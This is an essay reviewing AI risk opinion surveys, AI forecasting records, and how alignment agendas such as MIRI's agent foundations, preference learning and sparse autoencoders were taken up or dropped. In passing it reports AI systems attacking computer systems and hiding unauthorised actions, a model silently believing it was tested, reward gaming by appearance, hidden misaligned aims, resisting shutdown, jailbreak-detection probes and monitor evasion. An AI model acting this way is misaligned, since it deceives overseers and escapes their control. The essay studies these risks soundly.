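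In Field's survey, respondents who knew less about AI risk research were less worried about AI risk. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity explains about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Safety researchers, who made up 9% of respondents, could account for most of the correlation because they were far less likely than anyone else to call the risks overstated. If they also knew the term much better, say by one and a half standard deviations, their presence would produce a correlation of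 about −0.18 even if knowledge and opinion were unrelated among the other respondents. People also tend to read about dangers that already worry them, so the worry may come before the familiarity.

Field tested whether reading a short text would change respondents' opinions of AI risk. Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random, including an argument by Russell about alignment and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and reading one short text is very different from knowing the literature. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that explaining the arguments to sceptics would persuade them.

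### How expert forecasts of AI progress have fared

Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, unlike estimates of the chance of extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions to be settled. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

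| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the experts were less wrong. The four results aren't independent, because faster improvement in language models would raise all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Participants overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

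AI researchers also came to expect faster progress. In 2022, respondents to Grace's survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. One year later, after the release of ChatGPT, respondents gave the same chance for 2047.

However, of the 18 specific tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about in both 2016 and 2023, respondents moved their predictions later for 15. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing.

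The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, LEAP, about AI. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covering spring 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037, so the experts no longer expected the fastest progress. But only 63 of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier survey of the panel, were computer scientists. Many of the others were economists or worked at policy think tanks.

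Even the organisers of an expert survey can misdescribe its answers. The LEAP panel's first report gave a 23% probability of a "rapid" progress scenario by 2030. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel, pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. The organisers corrected the wording.

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so we can't use a good short-term record to decide whose estimates to trust. Grace and colleagues quote median estimates of 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, which might make us doubt their lower figure, but predicting fast progress is different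 from predicting extinction.

### Bengio, Hinton and LeCun

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They disagree about whether the technology might destroy humanity.

Bengio has described his earlier lack of concern as a mistake. In August 2023 he published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay about why rational colleagues with similar values disagree so strongly. For most of his career, human-level AI had seemed so remote that he hadn't thought about how others might misuse his research. In the essay, he calls this "wrong and short-sighted" and says he also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. ChatGPT changed his mind, but according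 to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared the experience to thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

Hinton changed his mind around the same time. When he left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, adding, "Obviously, I no longer think that." One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital system can share whatever each of them learns, which human brains can't do. According to Obsolete, he and Bengio were the lead signatories that month of a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

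LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that such fears were "complete B.S." One of his reasons is a form of the doubt about scaling described earlier. He thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which evolved in some social animals and which engineers needn't build into machines. And he expects developers to make AI safe gradually, as engineers did with aircraft.

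His first reason has become weaker as systems built on language models have improved. The second doesn't depend on how capable the systems are, but it doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, because a system could resist being switched off merely to finish its task, without any wish to dominate. His case therefore depends heavily on the third. Aircraft became safer because engineers could study each crash and correct the design. For that to work with AI, the first serious failures would have to be small enough to learn from, and neither side can show from current systems whether they will be.

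*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses figures from a campaign group's website to put LeCun's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at about 0% and Hinton's at about 50%. Such estimates are often offhand remarks, but the difference is real, and a simple account based on age would not predict it. Hinton, the oldest of the three, was 75 when he left Google and changed his mind, while LeCun is more than a decade younger and did not. Three people are too few to show that age is irrelevant, but they had similar careers and equally high standing, so differences in career or standing can't easily explain why they disagree.

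### Whether scepticism is just resistance

Some people who worry about AI risk think that sceptical AI researchers' interests explain their views. They argue that these researchers have spent their lives on the technology, depend on it for their salaries and reputations, and would find it painful to conclude that it might be a disaster. Bengio's account suggests that such interests can influence researchers' judgments. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism more generally towards people who assess a technology while having a financial or political stake in it.

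Researchers in industry are mostly about as worried about AI risk as those in academia, though we would expect them to be less worried if money drove their opinions. Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 5% in both groups, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, notes that the share naming existential risk as their main worry was also about the same in both. However, O'Donovan's team found that researchers in companies were more likely to think the public worries too much. People in industry were also less likely to answer Grace's survey, so the comparison could be missing the most dismissive of them.

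Bengio's testimony has a different problem. People who change their minds often see their old view as a kind of blindness. Someone who examined the same arguments and remained unconvinced would not describe their scepticism that way, so reports of motivated scepticism come mainly from former sceptics.

The source of a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, but a person's motives affect how much we should learn from their opinion. Suppose a researcher with a stake in AI would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. Hearing this researcher call AI safe should multiply our odds that it is safe by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. But it shouldn't make us think that AI is dangerous. We would have to judge the researcher's reasons instead, as we can with LeCun's.

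People who work on AI risk also have jobs, grants and reputations that depend on the danger being real. Two foundations that support such work, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for Grace's survey. Grace answers that such surveys have been easy to fund, which leaves little reason to please any particular funder. The heads of leading AI companies also signed the 2023 statement, and warning that your product may be dangerously powerful is a kind of advertisement. Bengio seems to have had a motive to dismiss the risk, at least at first. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". That makes his change of mind somewhat more informative than the opinion of someone who has always worked on AI risk, though it doesn't make his arguments any better.

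We can criticise one common reason for postponing safety research, that advanced AI is still far away, without guessing at anyone's motives. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was "too far away to be worth worrying about", while only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Many of these researchers seem to have objected to the timing of safety work. That objection depends on forecasts of AI progress, which have recently been too slow. Some respected researchers expected decades of warning in 2022, but anyone who still relies on that estimate should have revised it by now.

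## How alignment agendas have been taken up and dropped

Forecasts of AI progress also affect which alignment agendas are continued. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, parted with the team behind one of the field's oldest agendas because MIRI's leaders no longer expected the work to produce useful results in time. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind cut back on a much newer agenda after its own experiments gave poor results. In both cases, the decision-makers had backed the work.

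### Agent foundations

MIRI had changed its mind about basic questions before. According to its 2024 strategy statement, it started in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

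From 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, and in 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out a technical agenda. They asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should act when others can predict its decisions, and how to design one that doesn't resist correction. Textbook theories of rational choice mostly avoid these questions by assuming an agent that has unlimited time to think and stands outside the world it acts on. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a better theory before anyone built a highly capable system, because they doubted that testing alone could show it was safe.

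One of their problems concerns an agent deciding whether to build a more capable successor. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and the successor will follow the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. So for every statement P, T would have to prove:

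if T proves P, then P is true

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for a particular statement P, then T can also prove P itself. If T could prove this for every P, it could prove every statement, including false ones. An agent that reasons in T and must prove its successor's reasoning sound can therefore approve only a successor that uses a weaker system, and that successor's own successor would have to be weaker still. MIRI's researchers called the search for a solution the problem of "tiling agents". In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made some progress with logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A reasoner that uses it can come to trust its own future probabilities, even though it can't prove that its proofs are sound.

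Real AI systems don't choose their actions by proving theorems, so it was unclear how such results would help anyone build a safe one. Open Philanthropy, which became MIRI's largest funder, asked technical advisers to review the work in 2016, and most were unimpressed. The following year it nevertheless gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had been very positive about logical induction.

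### Learning from human preferences

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that people might build human-level AI with something close to existing machine learning, and that researchers should therefore work out how to align such systems. He knew MIRI's approach well, having written a 2013 paper with Yudkowsky and others on how a formal system can describe its own truth.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which offered a way to train a system on a goal that nobody can write down. A person watches pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score R that predicts these choices:

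P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the reward model predicts that the person will prefer A about 73% of the time. If the person keeps choosing B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Meanwhile, the system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly, and the person compares clips of the new behaviour. The researchers used about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

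They also ran into one of the method's main problems, which is that the people comparing clips reward what looks right to them. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

MIRI's leaders had a more general objection to relying on machine learning. Training selects a network for how it behaves during training, and many different internal aims could produce the same behaviour. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some of them at MIRI, developed this argument in 2019 and compared training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. If developers can't read a network's aims, they may not discover that those aims differ from the intended ones until the system is in a situation where the difference matters.

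Neither objection stopped the method from spreading. OpenAI used it to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT, and other companies did the same. It made products much better, which gave companies a reason to adopt it regardless of their views on the alignment problem. Most of the growth probably came from people who had never worked on agent foundations, and MIRI's leaders did not change their minds. In 2020 they were still pessimistic about most other people's proposals, and by 2024 they thought the field mostly worked on the wrong problems or assumed away the hardest parts.

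### How MIRI gave up on its own research

MIRI had already moved its main effort away from agent foundations in 2017. It began an engineering-heavy project to find a way to build AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. It kept most of this work private.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares, by then the executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He gave speed as part of the reason, writing that alignment researchers were working to a deadline and that it was better to give up on slow work and try something else.

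Few research leaders are so frank about a failure, but outsiders had seen too little of the research to check the verdict or point out a fixable mistake. MIRI added, however, that many people there, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

This statement concerned only the project begun in 2017, though people sometimes take it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. Work on agent foundations continued in public on a smaller scale. In the same update, MIRI praises Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. It also praises infra-Bayesianism, in which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel model a reasoner whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one.

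The agenda lost its place at MIRI because the institute's leaders stopped expecting any technical work to succeed in time. In its 2024 strategy statement, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed its leaders, who were also pleasantly surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took warnings of extinction. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. One dissenter wrote in a note to the statement that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that the institute should do more experiments and draw on agent foundations to support regulators.

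In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that this kind of work would yield significant results soon enough. Before deciding to part ways, MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding. They praised the team's "stellar work" and did not say that anyone had refuted it.

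MIRI raised more than $6 million in 2020 and skipped its usual winter fundraiser, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have caused the earlier change. Funding became a serious problem once the team had left. More than a month after losing his job, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he hadn't secured any funding and had opened an account where readers could support him directly. Former members set up a network for the field, but according to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, it received only small grants and the agenda still had no institutional home.

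A few people have continued this work. In *Understanding Trust*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Demski planned to work on tiling agents in 2025 and to mentor four people. Kosoy leads a small group building a mathematical theory of learning agents, and hopes eventually to prove that particular alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal on the same website, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher, but the request raised nothing.

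### Which objections still stand

Learning from preferences makes language models useful, but MIRI's objections were mainly about systems whose work people can't check or whose aims they can't see. Those objections have become harder to dismiss. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

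Behavioural tests also have the weakness that MIRI feared. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where Claude Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so, though this doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't believed this.

The main objection to agent foundations also stands, because after more than ten years nobody has shown how to use theorems about ideal agents to make a neural network safer. Someone could accept everything MIRI says about the weaknesses of preference learning and still doubt that agent foundations will fix them.

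### How a sparse autoencoder works

MIRI tried to find a way to build AI without opaque neural networks. Interpretability researchers have instead tried to make the networks less opaque, and from 2023 many of them relied on sparse autoencoders.

Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes it harder to study a network by the obvious method of looking at what activates each neuron. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts.

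A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the list of numbers x at some point inside the original network, its activations, and converts it into a much longer list of features f, most of which should be zero. Then it uses the features to rebuild the original list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

W and V are tables of weights, b and c are lists of adjustments, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the loss

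L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the activations. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, and λ sets how much that sum counts. Suppose λ is 0.1. An explanation with two features of strength 3 and 2 and an error of 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.0. Another with ten features of strength 1 and an error of only 0.2 has a loss of 0.2 + 1.0, or 1.2. Training therefore favours the shorter explanation, although it is less accurate. The formula also needs a limit on the size of the weights in V, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the loss by making every feature tiny and every weight huge. Google DeepMind's version counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

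The researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should learn. They hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, though the loss doesn't guarantee this, and they check by reading the passages that activate the feature.

### Two years of enthusiasm

In October 2023 Anthropic showed that a sparse autoencoder could extract thousands of fairly clear features from a very small language model. These were much easier to interpret than the model's individual neurons, whose median score was 0 on a scale from 0 to 14 for how well a person could explain them. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude produced text claiming to be the bridge.

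Other groups quickly took up sparse autoencoders. Scaling them to larger models became one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the start-up Goodfire, describes one trained on Meta's Llama 3. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who leads much of its interpretability research, was already discussing new obstacles that would have seemed premature to raise a year before.

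Bushnaq (2024) raised an early objection in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. He pointed out that if you replace a model's activations at one layer with the ones rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, so the features left out a lot of what the model used. Leo Gao, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, thought the point seemed true, although the comparison with computing power was hard to make precisely. He guessed that the method could be useful anyway.

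Bushnaq's objection showed that the autoencoders gave an incomplete account of a network, but a partial account might still be enough to catch a dangerous aim. To find out whether the autoencoders were useful, researchers had to compare them with another method on a task that mattered for its own sake. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* later noted that earlier successes each came from studying a single example, often without a rigorous comparison, and that researchers had published surprisingly few negative results.

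### The negative results of 2025

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, Google's Gemma 2 9B, from its internal activations. The standard tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, much like Rosenblatt's perceptron. They trained one probe on the raw activations and others on features from sparse autoencoders.

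They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. Some were harmful requests with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to trick the chatbot into complying. Others looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other sources, with kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that weren't in the training data.

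They expected the sparse autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar examples, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to pick up on coincidences in the training data.

Instead, the ordinary probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time on the unfamiliar examples. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

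The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder. Its score barely changed on familiar examples but fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or by 0.039 with the autoencoder trained on conversations. The rebuilt activations had apparently lost information that the probe needed.

The result is clear, but it doesn't rule out much. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, so a sparse autoencoder could at best have tied with it. Smith and colleagues had said that coming close would count as a success, and in hindsight they weren't sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat the probe, because "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoders had also helped improve the ordinary probe. One feature revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and the researchers removed this giveaway before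 they trained the probes.

Smith and colleagues wrote that they would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone. But other groups had found negative results when they used sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) had compared them with ordinary probes on many datasets, and the autoencoders rarely did better. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote that paper, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

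These researchers had not set out to discredit sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team wrote that "we really wanted SAEs to win". They kept finding promising results, but these disappeared each time they tried harder to find a good alternative to SAEs. The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

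### The case for keeping them

To use a linear probe, someone must decide what to look for and collect labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder may reveal something nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues made this argument themselves and continued to recommend sparse autoencoders for investigating strange behaviour and for finding flaws in data, such as the missing questions. They also thought some of the autoencoders' defects might be fixable. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws in data, so this advantage may be smaller than it looks.

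Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. In the same month as DeepMind's negative results, Anthropic (2025) published a large study that still began by finding interpretable features and then traced how they interact.

Anthropic's team later moved away from trying to explain whole networks in terms of interpretable components, and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey announced this in December 2026, saying the shift had happened over the past year. The reasons were mostly practical. The team needed to investigate misbehaviour that was already happening, and newer models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

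Subhash Kantamneni, the first author of the negative paper, has since helped develop an alternative at Anthropic called a natural language autoencoder. One language model describes a list of activations in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description. The method still compresses and rebuilds activations, but it replaces the long list of features with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to find the unspoken belief about being tested. The descriptions are easy to read, though training doesn't directly reward them for being true.

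### The return to neurons

The case for sparse autoencoders also rested on the idea that individual neurons were too muddled to study. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that this was a mistake, and one Cammarata had helped to make. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah had found a set of connections in an image network through which a car detector seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and this became the original example of superposition. Cammarata says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons, and that nobody seems to have published a second example of the right kind.

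Cammarata blames the muddled neurons in that network on its design and on weak tools for studying it. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

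The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". This progression makes sense once you have watched it happen, but with a little ingenuity a person can connect almost any two things.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, therefore tested whether descriptions of neurons make correct predictions. A language model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a better test than asking whether a description sounds right, although random text is easy to rule out. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of a model's neuron activations, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

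inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this measurement on 23 models, because the figure of 2.9% came from only one. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same limit, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number needed went up, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Each neuron could still have a single clear job, as Cammarata claims. A person who wanted to understand one prediction would nevertheless have a great many of them to read.

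In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts.

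So the earlier researchers were right that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but they may have concluded too much from it.

Neurons have not yet passed the kind of test that sparse autoencoders failed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons without using labels. Still, anyone who gave up on sparse autoencoders because ordinary probes beat them has the same reason to be cautious about neurons.

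Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect one method to suit every part of a network. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he thinks neurons are already fairly easy to study in the layers that contain them, while other parts will need learned features or something else. Superposition could describe neurons poorly but still be a good description of the activations that pass between layers, which is where DeepMind used its sparse autoencoders.

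### Why one change of mind took longer

Leading supporters of sparse autoencoders started to turn away from them about a year and a half after Anthropic's 2023 paper, while MIRI kept an agent foundations team for ten years after publishing its agenda. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers could test sparse autoencoders quickly. Anyone with a public model and some labelled examples could compare them with other methods, and several groups did. Supporters also accepted that the method ought to be useful for something. Mathematicians can check a theorem about ideal agents, but no experiment available today can show whether it will help control a system that doesn't exist yet.

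MIRI's leaders dropped their 2017 project after about three years because progress felt too slow, without needing a test to persuade them. Anthropic's interpretability team had access to the same negative results as everyone else in March 2025 but continued to work on learned features. Tests may have made it easier for researchers to change direction without making all of them do so.

The DeepMind researchers also had much less to lose by changing their minds. They kept their jobs and moved to other interpretability projects, where most of their skills were still useful. MIRI's team had spent years on mathematics that few other employers wanted, and its members had to look for money when the institute changed direction. People in that position have more reason to keep believing in an agenda, whatever the evidence.

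No eminent opponent had to retire or die in either case. Nanda and Cammarata were themselves among the established figures whom outsiders might have hesitated to contradict. MIRI's leaders also changed their minds, but about how much time was left, and the researchers who still believed in the agenda had to leave. Preference learning grew through newcomers and company funding.

### Whether the agendas were dropped too early

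Agent foundations would be most useful if governments halted AI development, as MIRI was trying to get them to do, because a halt might allow decades for slow theoretical work. The usual argument for ending the agenda assumes instead that powerful AI is only nine years away, in which case slow work is worth little. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that even during a halt, people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make humans smarter. Someone who doesn't share that view has a good reason to keep a few people working on the theory.

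A more ordinary reason is that the agenda is cheap, since Kosoy wanted to hire one person. Nobody can show that the work would have succeeded, and ten years without an application is some evidence against it. But the field seems to have shrunk from one well-funded team to a few scattered individuals because one institute changed its strategy, not because anyone found that the approach doesn't work. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee still called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI.

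It is harder to argue that sparse autoencoders were dropped too early. DeepMind reduced its investment, but its researchers said what would make them return to the method. Other groups kept working on it, so if it has a fixable flaw, somebody will probably find it.

The earlier decision to give up on neurons is the better candidate. If Cammarata is right, much of the field accepted superposition because of one misread example, then spent several years building tools to untangle something that was mostly not tangled. The decision looked reasonable in 2023, when researchers could explain almost no neurons with the best available tools. A few researchers kept studying neurons, and Tigges and colleagues cite work from nearly every year since. But Cammarata's essay is only two months old, and researchers were just as excited about sparse autoencoders two years ago.

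## Testing and improving expert choices among safety research proposals

The people who adopted and dropped those agendas relied on their own sense of what would prove useful, and nobody recorded how often they were right. Recent experiments have tested this kind of judgment on smaller questions by asking experts to choose the better of two proposals or predict which of two methods will work. Experts often disagree about which proposal is better, and in one small test, their predictions were no better than guessing.

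### How far safety researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models could judge safety research proposals, but first they had to measure how well people agree. They started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to participants in a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 then generated questions that might have motivated those proposals, and the final set of 45 questions yielded 135 new proposals. One of these was to test whether an AI system gets better at evading a monitor when it can observe details such as the monitor's response times.

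Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal in total.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues report that discussion raised this to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. But only 65 of the 353 preferences were held that strongly, and agreement across all of them fell slightly after discussion, to 49%. Each researcher's preferences were compared only with those of the two researchers who had held a separate discussion, so the 68% is at least not a result of people persuading each other.

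For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. This left the 92 clearest pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. But two safety researchers reading an ordinary pair are about as likely to disagree as to agree.

The recorded discussions explain some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reader can correct mistakes like these. But in 23% of cases the researchers disagreed about factual questions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

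### Agreement and accuracy

None of this shows which proposals were better, because the study didn't carry them out. Suppose there is a right answer, each of two experts finds it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% would then mean that each expert is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. Experts who seem to agree only by chance may therefore still have some skill.

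The formula fails if experts share a bias, because they can then agree perfectly on poor choices, like the imaginary committees that Cortes and Lawrence described. The ten researchers in the study came from just two organisations, a fellowship programme called MATS and a research centre called Constellation, so they probably share some mistakes. High agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

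The same problem affects the scores of AI models. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, we would expect the best score to be about 60%. There are some signs that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much credit for answering it closely, despite instructions not to.

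The other models all scored within the range that guessing could produce. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. These models were bad at predicting the preferences of ten particular people. They might also be bad at choosing research, but the test doesn't measure that.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) instead gave models the research literature up to 2025 and measured how closely their proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. The models did fairly well on broad directions and much worse on concrete approaches. However, this standard would count a valuable proposal as a miss if the whole field had overlooked it. For example, a 2003 proposal to work on deep neural networks would have scored badly.

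### Predicting which method will work

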